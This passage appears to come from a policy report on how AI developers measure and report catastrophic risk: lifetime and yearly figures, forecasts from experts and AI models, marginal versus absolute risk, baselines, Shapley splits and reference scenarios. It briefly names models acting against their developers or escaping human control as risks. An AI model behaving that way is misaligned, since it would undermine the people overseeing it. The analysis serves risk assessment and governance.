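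A model version may be in use for only months, so estimating risk over its lifetime requires fewer guesses about the distant future. The estimate also needs to state how long that lifetime is. A 0.5% risk over six months is a yearly rate of about 1%, while a 0.8% risk over two years is about 0.4% a year, so the version with the lower lifetime risk has the higher yearly rate.

Both kinds of figure can go out of date before the period ends. The workshop participants generally agreed that estimates should be updated when the evidence changes, not only on fixed dates. Their examples include a much more capable model, a new kind of attack and the failure of a core assumption. A developer could list such events in its report so that readers know when to stop relying on the figure.

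### Public forecasts that cannot be ranked

Some public statements about AI catastrophe can't be checked because they leave out the period or the event. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock found that many experts make similarly vague predictions. His remedy, according to *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026), was to define the event by some objective measure and set a deadline.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people and AI models predict events, ran its regular survey of AI experts from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the exact definition of a catastrophe that the forecasters used. The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050.

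Individual statements are usually less specific. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and that he personally thought this was ">10% within the next decade" (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). A year earlier Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was asked about his "p(doom)" and gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly" (Axios, *Amodei on AI*, 2025). Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, says the term can mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control.

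A fourth estimate comes from 272 experts in a study that the University of Queensland (2026) announced in June. They judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes within five years if nobody acted to reduce them.

| Forecaster | Probability | Event | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert in the institute's survey | 0.3% and 2% | AI directly causes a catastrophe, and within five years more than a tenth of those alive at the outset are dead | By 2030 and by 2050 | Forecasting Research Institute |
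| Evan Hubinger | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | The decade from September 2026 | Axios |
| Dario Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None stated | Axios |
| 272 experts | More than 10% for each of 18 risks | More than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or global collapse of democracy and civil rights | Five years | University of Queensland |

The percentages alone do not show who is most pessimistic. Amodei named neither an event nor a deadline, so he could think extinction within ten years is more likely than Hubinger does, or much less likely. The 272 experts gave a much higher probability than the institute's panel over a similar period, but $100 billion in losses is enough to meet their definition, while the panel's event would kill more than 800 million people. Severity alone can produce a gap this large, since the same panel put the chance of an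 AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage at 62% by 2050.

Hubinger's figure is also hard to compare with the panel's 0.3% by 2030. If the yearly risk were constant, his 10% over a decade would imply about 4.4% by the end of 2030. But according to the radio station Gaydio, he also wrote that "the risk from present models is low" and that his worry was superintelligence built by AI itself, so most of his 10% may belong to later years. His figure is easier to compare with the panel's 2% for a catastrophe by 2050. Human extinction by 2036 would count as such a catastrophe, so Hubinger must put the probability of one by 2050 above 10%. He is more pessimistic than the median expert, but we would have to ask him the panel's question to know by how much.

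Neither Hubinger's figure nor Amodei's describes a particular model. Anthropic can therefore rate the misalignment risk of its current models "low" without contradicting one of its senior researchers, who expects a 10% chance of extinction within a decade.

Repeating an estimate can also add precision that the original lacked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives Amodei's estimate as a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades, and links to the Axios report. But Amodei does not mention extinction or a period of decades in that report.

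### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

The Forecasting Research Institute launched its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* in September 2026. Each week, four leading AI models answer the same questions about catastrophe for periods from six months to the end of the century, and at several levels of severity. Each model chooses its own web searches, reads the sources and submits probabilities with a short explanation. The headline figure is the median of the four models' probabilities.

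The institute chooses the models by their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. At launch they were GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. The table shows their 10 September forecasts for a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population, with AI as the immediate cause. The last column gives the average yearly risk that the forecasts imply for each period.

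| Deadline | Probability by then | Stretch since the previous deadline | Implied yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0.01% | First year | 0.01% |
| End of 2030 | 0.47% | About 3.3 years | 0.14% |
| End of 2050 | 6% | 20 years | 0.29% |
| End of 2100 | 12.3% | 50 years | 0.14% |

The forecast for 2050 is 25 times higher than the 0.24% obtained by applying the constant-risk formula to the first-year figure. The human panel's answers imply a much steadier risk of 0.06% to 0.09% a year throughout the century. The AI models' forecasts therefore differ from the experts' in both how great the danger is and when it is greatest, and a single figure for 2050 would show only part of that difference.

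AIRO also estimates how the risk depends on AI progress. The models' estimated probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rises by a factor of 1.42 if capabilities in six months are at the 75th percentile of each model's own forecast. The experts' estimates vary more, from 0.08% by 2030 if progress is slow to 1% if it is rapid, but their scenarios are also further apart.

AIRO's questions are consistent, but its answers may still be unreliable. The four models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. AI models have matched the best human forecasters on the institute's benchmark, but Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that they did significantly worse on conditional questions when the institute tested them about a year earlier. He adds that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance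 of solving one of mathematics' Millennium Problems that year, and AI had solved one by the end of November.

Jackson and colleagues also raise a concern about circularity, since the models making the estimates share their basic design with the models being assessed. There is no record of AI catastrophes to check the estimates against. Estimates of smaller losses are easier to check, and Harford sees this as an advantage of AIRO's range of severity levels, because smaller losses might provide evidence about larger risks.

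AIRO's severity levels still need careful reading because some combine deaths with illness and economic damage, counting 100,000 deaths the same as $220 billion. That values a death at $2.2 million, less than a sixth of the value the US Department of Transportation uses.

The date of a forecast matters too. The 2050 figure was 6% at launch, but Harford's column gives it as less than 5%. A figure "by 2030" also covers less time as 2030 approaches, so if the yearly risk stayed the same, AIRO's 0.47% would fall to about 0.25% by September 2028. A rolling period, such as the next 12 months, avoids this misleading drop.

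### What to divide the risk by

AIRO and the expert survey cover AI as a whole. A developer has to decide how much of the world's AI to include in its own figure, and if two developers decide differently, their ranking can reverse.

In this invented example, company A has a 0.6% chance over a year of causing an attack that kills at least 50 people, and company B has a 0.4% chance. A runs two model versions all year for 100 million users, who send 100 billion queries. B releases four versions, each replacing the last after three months. Its 20 million users, many of whom run automated agents, send 200 billion queries.

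| Denominator | Company A | Company B | Riskier company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, per year | 0.6% | 0.4% | A |
| Model version | 0.3% | 0.1% | A |
| Year of deployment of one version | 0.3% | 0.4% | B |
| Million users | 0.006% | 0.02% | B |
| Billion queries | 0.006% | 0.002% | A |
| Whole industry, if A and B are the only developers | 1.0% | 1.0% | No ranking |

Each row gives a legitimate measure, but some are easy to manipulate. B could halve its risk per version by releasing eight versions instead of four. A could halve its risk per query by attracting another 100 billion queries about homework and recipes, without preventing any attacks. The public is exposed to the total risk, so the developer's yearly figure is the best guide to how much danger the company creates. The figure per year of deployment is more useful for comparing one version with the next.

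A developer could publish yearly figures for the company and for each version, along with the months of deployment, users and queries it assumed. Readers could then calculate the other rows themselves. They need the assumed amount of use because risk does not always grow in proportion to use. A determined criminal group will probably find a popular model whether the model has 10 million users or 100 million. Accidents caused by autonomous agents may depend much more on how many agents are running.

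The developer also has to define what counts as a version. Jackson and colleagues prefer to assess the whole system, including its tools and interfaces, because these affect what people can do with the model. By that reasoning, a model needs a new estimate when it gets new tools, weaker safeguards or a different release condition, even if its name stays the same. The effect of a change in release condition on the incident rate is a separate calculation.

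Adding up developers' figures gives a rough check on all of them. If five companies each reported a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe on AIRO's scale, the total would be about 0.5%, or 50 times AIRO's first-year forecast. Either the companies or AIRO would be badly wrong, unless the companies had counted the same events. For example, two companies could both count an attack if the attacker used one company's model to plan it and the other's to write code.

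### Before release and after withdrawal

Some risks begin before the public can use a model. Employees may use it for months, during which it could act against its developer's wishes or someone could steal it. A report on "the first year after release" would leave these months out, so the period should start with the first internal use, with separate figures for the time before and after release. Dividing the risk by the number of users makes little sense before release. A 0.1% risk from a model with 5,000 staff users works out at 20% per million users, more than a thousand times company A's figure, although the total risk is lower.

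Harm can also appear long after a developer withdraws a model. Someone might use it in 2027 to design a pathogen that they release in 2029. Suppose use of the model during 2027 creates a 0.3% chance of a mass-casualty attack that year and a further 0.5% chance of one later. A report that counts harm occurring in 2027 would give 0.3%, while one that counts harm resulting from use in 2027 would give about 0.8%. Counting harm by date of use suits developers better because they can control when people use the model, but not when an attacker acts. This method needs a cut-off, such as five years after the last use, so that companies track the consequences for the same length of time.

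A developer cannot end the use of a model once people have downloaded its weights. It can stop distributing the weights but cannot recall the copies, and users can remove the safeguards. A lifetime probability for such a model therefore has no natural end point. Yearly figures can also mislead. If a hosted model has a 0.4% yearly risk and its developer withdraws it after one year, its total risk is 0.4%. An open model with a 0.1% yearly risk has a lower yearly figure, but its risk over ten years is about 1%.

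Even that total is correct only if the risk stays constant. Better tools could make an old open model more dangerous, while better defences could make it less dangerous, and attackers may switch to newer models. A developer of an open-weight model could report the risk for each of the first few years and the cumulative risk over a fixed period, such as ten years from release. A developer of a hosted model could report the risk over the same period, mark the expected withdrawal date and include any delayed harm.

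## Choosing between total risk and added risk

Criminals attacked hospitals and banks long before AI models could help them. A developer that estimates how many attacks will follow a model's release therefore has to choose whether to report all of them or only those that would not have happened without its model.

Absolute risk is the total risk of a kind of harm with the model in the world. Marginal risk is the difference between that total and the risk under a stated baseline:

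$$\Delta R = R_{\text{with model}} - R_{\text{baseline}}$$

If 130 serious cyberattacks a year would happen with a model available and 100 without it, the absolute risk is 130 attacks a year and the marginal risk is 30. For a harm that only AI could cause, such as a model escaping human control, the risk without AI is zero, so the marginal risk measured against a no-AI baseline equals the absolute risk.

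Koessler and colleagues usually prefer limits on the marginal risk when AI worsens an existing danger. They add that the increase should be stated as an absolute amount, not a percentage. A 5% rise in cybercrime losses of $500 billion a year adds $25 billion, while a 100% rise in a one-in-a-million chance of losing the same sum adds $500,000 in expected losses.

Both terms in the formula describe the same year, so marginal risk compares that year with and without the model, not the years before and after its release. Suppose attacks fall from 100 to 95 in the year after a model's release because hospitals have improved their defences. If they would have fallen to 70 without the model, the model added 25 attacks even though the total went down.

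The word "absolute" can also cause confusion. Anthropic promises to analyse the "remaining absolute risk" from each threat, meaning the risk left after its own safeguards. This definition leaves unclear whether the figure includes attacks that would have happened anyway.

### The baselines in use

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) measures the additional harm in its misuse thresholds against a world without generative AI. OpenAI's lower biological threshold compares a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. For AI that speeds up AI research, OpenAI uses its own researchers' productivity in 2024 as the baseline. Its cyber thresholds have no stated baseline, as Anterola and colleagues point out. These OpenAI thresholds come from its April 2025 framework, which the company was rewriting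 in August 2026, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Anthropic used to compare attackers who had full access to a model with attackers who had the online resources available in 2023. Its current policy gives no baseline for known biological and chemical weapons. For novel weapons, the policy's example of a baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

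Other companies compare a new model with what is already available. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes the practices of six large member developers as of June 2025. Microsoft considered what a model added to current tools, including open-weight models. Meta asked whether a model enabled something "net new" that other frontier models did not, and Amazon compared a model with public research and existing tools.

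Developers also compare a model with their own earlier models, mainly to decide whether it needs a new assessment. Google DeepMind checks whether a version is meaningfully more capable than the last one it fully assessed. Anthropic publishes an extra analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already publicly analysed.

Choosing a different baseline can change a risk estimate more than choosing a different model. In an invented example, 150 attacks a year would happen with a new model on the market.

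| Baseline | Developer that uses it | Attacks under the baseline | Attacks the model adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No generative AI | Google DeepMind | 100 | 50 |
| Tools of 2021 | OpenAI (biology) | 102 | 48 |
| Best AI models of 2023 | Anthropic (novel weapons) | 110 | 40 |
| Other companies' current models | Meta, Microsoft | 143 | 7 |
| Current models plus the developer's previous version | Google DeepMind (to decide on reassessment) | 147 | 3 |

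A single company can use several of these baselines in one assessment. Google DeepMind's thresholds assume a world without generative AI, but when the company judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may take other companies' models into account. "Added risk" could therefore mean 50 attacks at one stage of its process and 7 at another.

### Two equivalent models

If baselines include other companies' models, two companies can each report no added risk even though their models together increase attacks. Suppose 100 attacks a year would happen without models A and B, which are equally useful to attackers and equally well guarded. If either company releases its model, attacks rise to 130. If both do, attacks stay at 130, because everyone who wanted a model's help already had it.

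If both companies use a fixed baseline with neither model, each reports 30 added attacks, and the reports sum to 60, twice the real increase. If each uses a moving baseline that includes the other company's model, both report zero, and neither company's figure includes the 30 attacks. Each zero is correct in a narrow sense, since withdrawing either model alone would prevent no attacks, but withdrawing both would prevent 30.

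The order of release matters too. If A comes out first, its developer reports 30 and B's developer later reports zero. The two figures add up to the right total, but when A's developer updates its report the following year, its figure also becomes zero. Koessler and colleagues ask whether a baseline should include models that competitors have yet to release. If it did, and A and B were due out in the same week, both developers could report zero before either model was released. Koessler and colleagues warn that each developer might then behave recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to.

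Game theory offers a way to divide the 30 attacks so that the shares add up. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of cooperation. It takes every order in which the models could have arrived, works out what each model adds in each order, and averages the results. With $R(\varnothing)$ for the risk with neither model, A's share is

$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[R(A) - R(\varnothing)] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,[R(A,B) - R(B)] = \tfrac{1}{2}(30) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0) = 15.$$

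B's share is also 15. The table applies the three methods to this case and to two others. In one, A has stronger safeguards. In the other, attackers need both models, perhaps A to plan an attack and B to write the code.

| Case | Attacks with A only, B only, both | Fixed baseline (A, B) | Moving baseline (A, B) | Shapley split (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent models | 130, 130, 130 | 30, 30 | 0, 0 | 15, 15 |
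| A has stronger safeguards | 110, 130, 130 | 10, 30 | 0, 20 | 5, 25 |
| Attackers need both | 100, 100, 130 | 0, 0 | 30, 30 | 15, 15 |

When attackers need both models, the moving baseline gives the higher figures, even though people usually think of it as the lenient one. Only the Shapley shares add up to 30 in every case.

The Shapley split has its own drawbacks. If a third company released an equivalent model, A's share would fall from 15 attacks to 10 with no change in A. The calculation also needs a risk estimate for every combination of models, which means 4 estimates for two models and 4,096 for twelve. A developer that knows only its own model well could not produce these estimates, although a regulator with access to several companies' data might produce rough ones. Withdrawing A would not prevent 15 attacks, so the share cannot be used to predict the effect of withdrawing a model.

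### Risk creep and careful developers

A moving baseline also lets risk build up when each new model is slightly more dangerous than the ones before it, which the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep". Suppose every company accepts up to 5 extra attacks a year on top of what existing models make possible, and ten releases in a row add 4 each. Every company has kept to its limit, but attacks have risen from 100 to 140 a year. If the limit of 5 had applied to the total increase since a fixed date, the second release would have broken it.

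One reckless release can have the same effect immediately. If a company releases a model without safeguards that raises attacks from 140 to 180, a competitor's equally dangerous model then adds no further attacks. The Frontier Model Forum points out that such a release shifts the baseline for everyone.

Tests of how much a model helps people can also hide the trend when the baseline is the previous year's models. If 10% of novices could complete a dangerous laboratory task with 2021 tools, 40% can with last year's models and 45% can with a new one, the new model adds 5 percentage points over last year's models but 35 over the 2021 tools. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) calls this a "shifting goalpost" and suggests a fixed baseline year to prevent it.

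Google DeepMind compares a version with the last one it fully assessed, which gives some protection against small improvements adding up unnoticed within one company. Ten updates that each improve a model by 5% might all look minor compared with the version just before, but together they make the model 63% better than the version the company assessed.

A fixed baseline can penalise careful developers. The Frontier Model Forum argues that a fixed standard could hold back a company whose competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards, and that companies might be unable to meet one without industry-wide rules. In the case above where A has stronger safeguards, B is already on the market and attacks stand at 130. A alone would add 10 attacks to the original 100, so a limit of 5 over the fixed baseline would keep A off the market. Attacks would stay at 130, and the people who might have used A would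 use B.

Anthropic gave similar reasons for rewriting its policy in February 2026. The company had committed to reducing its models' absolute risk to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. It now argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It acknowledges that this has not yet happened.

The argument works only if the competitor's model is a real substitute. If A could find security flaws that B could not, keeping A off the market would prevent attacks, so the argument is weakest for whichever company has the most capable model. The penalty also comes from the limit, not the measurement. A's developer could report 10 added attacks over the fixed baseline and zero over models already on the market, then argue openly that the zero justifies a release.

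Fixed baselines also become outdated. The Frontier Model Forum notes that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a war that creates new groups of attackers. A developer can account for this by estimating how many attacks would happen this year, with today's attackers and defences, if nobody had AI tools newer than 2021. This estimate becomes more speculative every year, as fewer people work without AI.

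The Frontier Model Forum suggests one possible approach, in which developers commit to safeguards at least as strict as the current norm and share enough information for others to do the same. This could stop a company from falling behind its competitors, but it would not help if the norm were too weak.

### Adjusting safeguards to match competitors

Some frameworks let a company relax its safeguards because of what its competitors have done. OpenAI may do so if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has built or released a model at its High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. It must also meet three conditions:

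- it judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- it publicly acknowledges the change
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim

The clause drew criticism when OpenAI published it in April 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported. The conditions limit how far the company can relax its safeguards, but they allow a loss that would only show up later. With B on the market and attacks at 130, A's developer could relax its safeguards until A alone would add 29 attacks instead of 10. The total would stay at 130, and A would still be slightly better guarded than B. If B's safeguards then became stronger than A's relaxed ones, A's developer would have to tighten its own again to meet the third condition. But if B's developer withdrew its model, attacks would fall only to 129 until A's developer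 restored its original safeguards. If A's developer had kept those safeguards in place, attacks would have fallen to 110 at once.

Google DeepMind's provisions are looser. When it assesses remaining risk, the company may consider whether similarly capable public models have few safeguards. If they do, it regards the risk added by its own release as probably low. It may also adjust the security it recommends for a model if comparable public models have weaker security. These provisions do not require the company to announce that it has relied on them, or to stay more protective than the developers of those public models.

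Anthropic requires its risk report to compare its capabilities and safeguards with those of competitors if it judges the industry-wide risk to be high and justifies going ahead partly by its own small contribution to that risk. The report must also explain how the comparison affected the decision, what benefits the company expects, and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. If its small contribution is a major reason for the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body within Anthropic's governance, must approve the report.

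Competitors' positions can also make Anthropic's policy stricter. If the company has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it promises to delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with similarly capable models can make such an argument, it promises to match or exceed their efforts to reduce risk.

People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up in the rewrite. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company had always warned it might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. GovAI thinks being honest about such constraints is better than retaining commitments the company would not follow, but worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

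### From open weights to every release

The marginal-risk argument became prominent in a debate about open weights, when many people feared that criminals would download models, remove the safeguards and use them for fraud or weapons. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues replied that the relevant danger was only what open models added to the danger already posed by closed models, web search and other existing technology. They reviewed research on several kinds of misuse and found it insufficient to establish the size of that added danger.

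Within about a year, developers were applying the same reasoning to closed models. Meta built its framework around "net new" outcomes. OpenAI made "net new" one of five criteria for deciding which dangers to track, and credits Meta's framework as one influence. Kapoor and colleagues had used this reasoning to ask critics of open release for better evidence, but companies can now use it to justify their own releases.

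Open models are now part of the baseline. Nobody can recall a downloaded model, so each open release permanently raises the level of risk against which companies such as Microsoft measure the next model. It was reasonable to compare one open model with a search engine to find out what that model added, but comparing each new model with the last open one leads to risk creep, where total risk keeps rising even though each comparison shows only a small increase.

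### Harm caused and harm prevented

A model that helps attackers can also help defenders find and fix security flaws. Gross added harm counts only the attacks the model enables, while net added harm subtracts the attacks it prevents. If a model enables 30 attacks a year and prevents 12, the gross figure is 30 and the net figure is 18.

Anterola and colleagues report gross harm in their cyber calculation by setting the defensive benefit to zero. They describe the result as an upper bound and say a parallel model of defence is needed. The formula for marginal risk gives a net figure because total risk with the AI model available already accounts for every attack that defenders have stopped. Crime statistics are also net, so researchers can check a net estimate against them more easily than a gross one.

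Subtracting the benefits can still mislead, because the developer may be able to provide them without the harm. Suppose giving the model only to vetted defenders would prevent 10 attacks and enable none, cutting the yearly total from 100 to 90. A public release would enable 30 attacks and prevent 12, raising the total from 100 to 118. That is 18 more attacks than with no release, but 28 more than with vetted access. If the developer can choose either kind of release, the comparison with vetted access is the one that matters. Anthropic faced this kind of choice with Mythos Preview and gave it to selected organisations.

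Other benefits, such as faster medical research, do not reduce the number of cyberattacks, so they do not belong in the risk estimate. Koessler and colleagues define risk by harm alone and consider benefits when deciding how much risk is acceptable. Anthropic similarly requires a separate explanation of whether the benefits justify the risks. If a company subtracted lives saved by new drugs from deaths in biological attacks, a dangerous model could have a negative risk estimate, and readers could not tell how many people the attacks might kill.

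### Which figure for which decision

The different figures suit different decisions.

| Decision | Most useful figure |
|---|---|
| How much hospitals and governments should spend on defences | Absolute risk |
| Whether AI models together have made the world more dangerous | Risk that all models add over a fixed baseline |
| Whether one developer should delay or withdraw a model | Risk added over the other models available |
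| Whether an update needs a new assessment | Risk added over the last version assessed |
| How companies should share the cost of a compensation fund | Shapley split |
| How strong the safeguards against misuse should be | Gross added harm |
| Whether to release a model publicly or only to vetted users | Net added harm of each option |

If developers published only absolute risk, A and B would both report 130 attacks, and readers could not tell how much each had contributed. A developer that published only marginal risk could report zero even when attacks were 30% higher than they would have been without AI. Anthropic has already committed in its policy to acknowledging when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models.

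Publishing three totals would give readers the information they need for most of these decisions. In the example of two equivalent models, A's developer would report 130 attacks with all current models available, 130 with all of them except A, and 100 with no generative AI. Readers could subtract to find that A adds no attacks when the other models are available, and that generative AI as a whole adds 30. Separate figures for attacks enabled and attacks prevented would also let them distinguish gross harm from net harm.

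This requires developers to estimate the effects of competitors' models, which they know less well than their own. The totals may also be too uncertain to subtract. If 130 and 100 could each be wrong by 20 in either direction, and the errors are unrelated, the difference could be anywhere from −10 to 70. Estimating the added attacks directly, from how the model helps attackers, and adding them to a baseline shared by all developers is better. An error in the baseline would then shift every developer's total by the same amount and leave the differences between them unchanged.

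## Agreeing on reference scenarios

Even with a shared baseline, two developers can estimate the risk of different attacks. If developer A models a criminal gang's attack on a hospital network and developer B models a foreign intelligence service's attack on a power grid, B's figure might be lower only because few groups want to attack a power grid. To find out whether B's model is safer, each developer would have to estimate the risk for the other's scenario too.

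A reference scenario is a harm pathway described in the same words for every developer, so that all of them estimate the same thing.

### What a scenario has to fix

The table uses an invented attack on a hospital to show what the description needs to cover.

| Element | Example | What could happen if it were left open |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | A criminal group of five people with ordinary IT skills | One developer assumes amateurs, whom a model helps a great deal, and another assumes experts, whom it helps less |
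| Target | A hospital group with average defences | One developer assumes a much better defended hospital, so fewer attacks succeed |
| Resources | $50,000 and six months | A group with $5 million could hire experts and might not need a model |
| Release condition | Anyone can open an account | One developer assumes vetted customers only, which excludes most criminals |
| Safeguards | Those in force at release, against attackers who try to get round them | One developer assumes that the safeguards always work |
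| End of the harm count | Patients' deaths within 30 days, including patients sent to other hospitals | One developer counts only deaths in the building on the day |

Release conditions and safeguards differ between companies, so a scenario that assumed the same ones for every company would hide the work of a careful developer. Each developer could give one figure for its model as released and another for the same model with public access and no safeguards. The second figure would also indicate the danger if someone stole the model.

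A loss estimate can depend more on where the count of harm stops than on which attack is chosen. The Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) gives insurers' estimates of what they would lose in hypothetical attacks, which the US Treasury collects under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act. An attack in Newark, New Jersey, would cost the insurers about $1.5 billion. An attack on data centres in Ashburn, Virginia, would cost them about $1.6 billion in property damage and workers' injuries. It would also disrupt the cloud services that run in those data centres, and the resulting cyber claims would bring the total to about $14.6 billion.

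Neither total includes liability claims, such as lawsuits against a building's owner. The Treasury has asked about these only once, in 2020, because insurers find them hard to predict. Such claims made up 12% of losses from the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to one estimate cited by the Federal Insurance Office.

### Common scenarios in insurance, banking and nuclear power

Several industries already make firms analyse the same imaginary disasters.

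| Field | Who writes the scenarios | How often they change | What becomes comparable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lloyd's of London | Lloyd's, apart from two that each syndicate writes | After regular reviews | Syndicates' losses from the same event |
| US bank stress tests | The Federal Reserve | Every year | Banks' losses and remaining capital in the same recession |
| Nuclear power | The regulator, through its rules and guidance | Rarely, sometimes not for decades | Whether each reactor stays within the same safety limits |
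| US terrorism insurance | The Treasury | Every year | Insurers' losses from the same attack |

Lloyd's is a market in which separate groups of underwriters, called syndicates, sell insurance. *Realistic Disaster Scenarios (RDS)* lists eleven compulsory scenarios, including a Florida windstorm, a Japanese earthquake, terrorism and cyber risks. Because every syndicate estimates its loss from the same events, Lloyd's can monitor the total for the whole market. Each syndicate also writes two scenarios of its own, for large losses the list misses, and reports on specialist events such as an aircraft collision if its estimated loss exceeds a threshold.

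Organizations can agree on the wording of a scenario and still interpret it differently. A Lloyd's Market Association (LMA) panel has been helping to develop new scenarios, including a limited war in the South China Sea, and the LMA (2026) reports that classifying industries consistently has been a challenge. If one syndicate classifies a chip factory as electronics and another as manufacturing, they will report different losses from identical policies in a scenario that hits electronics. AI developers could similarly disagree about what a phrase like "critical infrastructure" covers.

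The Federal Reserve makes banks' results more comparable by estimating the losses of all 32 banks itself under one scenario. In the 2026 scenario, unemployment peaks at 10%, house prices fall by about 30% and commercial property prices fall by 39%, according to regreport.info's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026). Because the Federal Reserve makes every estimate, differences between banks come from their loans and investments, not from their choice of model. AI developers' estimates would be less comparable if each developer used its own methods to assess a common scenario.

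Nuclear regulators require plants to be able to withstand certain accidents, called design-basis accidents, without releasing dangerous amounts of radiation. The best-known example is a sudden break in the largest pipe carrying cooling water to the reactor. Under US rules, the operator must show that the metal around the fuel would stay below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C). The result is pass or fail, so two reactors can both pass even if such a break is ten times as likely in one of them.

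The U.S. Department of the Treasury has set a new attack scenario every year since 2017, according to its *2026 Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Data Call* (2026). It specifies the number of deaths and injuries and the extent of the property damage, so insurers do not have to guess them. The individual returns are confidential, and small insurers are exempt from the question. Changing the scenario each year also hides trends. The rise from $1.5 billion to $14.6 billion reflects a different scenario and is almost no evidence of whether insurers took on more risk.

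All four exercises mainly concern what would happen if the event occurred. The firms do not have to agree on how likely it is, which for AI is often the harder question. Common scenarios would help AI developers less than they have helped banks, unless the developers also shared a way of estimating likelihood.

### Scenarios for AI

Google DeepMind already uses the term "reference scenarios" in its threshold for severe harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which depends on how much a model helps people in such scenarios. In April 2026 it added a lower level for significant but not severe harm, and the new level uses the same term. The company says it has developed specific scenarios for each risk area, but its framework does not describe them or define the term. The scenarios may make Google DeepMind's own assessments more consistent, but another developer could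 not apply them.

An expert meeting at Oxford University in 2025 favoured a more public approach. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) recommends a core set of representative scenarios for risks that nobody can yet quantify. A scenario that happened in full would belong to the highest tier of risk, and partial versions to lower tiers. The paper also suggests that government AI institutes supply information about the threats that models face in the world. This makes sense for reference scenarios, because a developer knows its own model well but has no special knowledge of how many criminal groups are planning attacks on hospitals.

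Manipulation is harder to describe than an attack. The EU's Signatory Taskforce, a forum for companies that have signed the Code of Practice, discussed manipulation scenarios in 2026. Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold, which the company calls exploratory, concerns models that can substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. A scenario would have to specify whose beliefs change, by how much, and where to stop counting harm. The count could stop at the change in belief, at a vote or purchase that follows, or at the consequences of that vote years later.

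*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) contains the most developed proposal for producing scenarios. One group writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates its probability and the losses it would cause. The underwriters also take account of any real incidents in the meantime. The organisation running the process combines the underwriters' answers into a revised risk estimate, publishes it with the story, and commissions the next story.

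Carpenter and colleagues use a standard insurance model for the losses. If $N(t)$ is the number of catastrophes up to time $t$ and $Z_i$ is the loss from each, the total loss is

$$X(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{N(t)} Z_i.$$

If the underwriters expect one catastrophe of a given type every 500 years, with an average loss of $5 billion, the expected loss is $10 million a year. The model supports keeping the writers and underwriters independent, because people who have spent weeks making a story convincing are probably poor judges of how likely it is.

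Deciding how much detail a scenario should include is difficult. Carpenter and colleagues use the example of a Treasury scenario about a radioactive car bomb in Atlanta, which specified the street corner, the hour and the wind. Such detail helps insurers work out which buildings they would have to pay for. But the probability of a bomb at that corner at 11:00 on that day is practically zero, and the Treasury did not ask for that probability. Underwriters who have to give a probability need to know which other attacks count as the same scenario, and Carpenter and colleagues do not settle which details matter. An AI scenario could define a broad class of attacks for estimating likelihood and describe one typical case in detail for estimating harm.

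### What a list leaves out

Any list omits some pathways. Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those people have imagined and those nobody has imagined. Writing stories moves events from the last group to the middle one, but it cannot reveal how many remain in the last. They also warn against assuming that nothing can be worse than the worst event so far, which Nassim Taleb called the Lucretius problem.

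A developer that adds up its listed scenarios and calls the result its total risk has implicitly put the risk from everything else at zero. The total needs another term:

$$R = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_n + r_{\text{other}},$$

where each $r_i$ is the expected number of incidents a year in one scenario and $r_{\text{other}}$ is a stated allowance for the rest.

For common harms, a developer can use past incidents to estimate roughly how much risk the listed scenarios miss. If 30 of the last 40 serious incidents fitted a listed scenario, the other 10 suggest an allowance of a third of the listed total. Catastrophes have no such record, so a developer could instead track how much each new round of scenario writing adds to the total. If the tenth round still adds 20%, the list is far from complete. If it adds 1%, the list may be nearly complete, or the writers may have run out of ideas.

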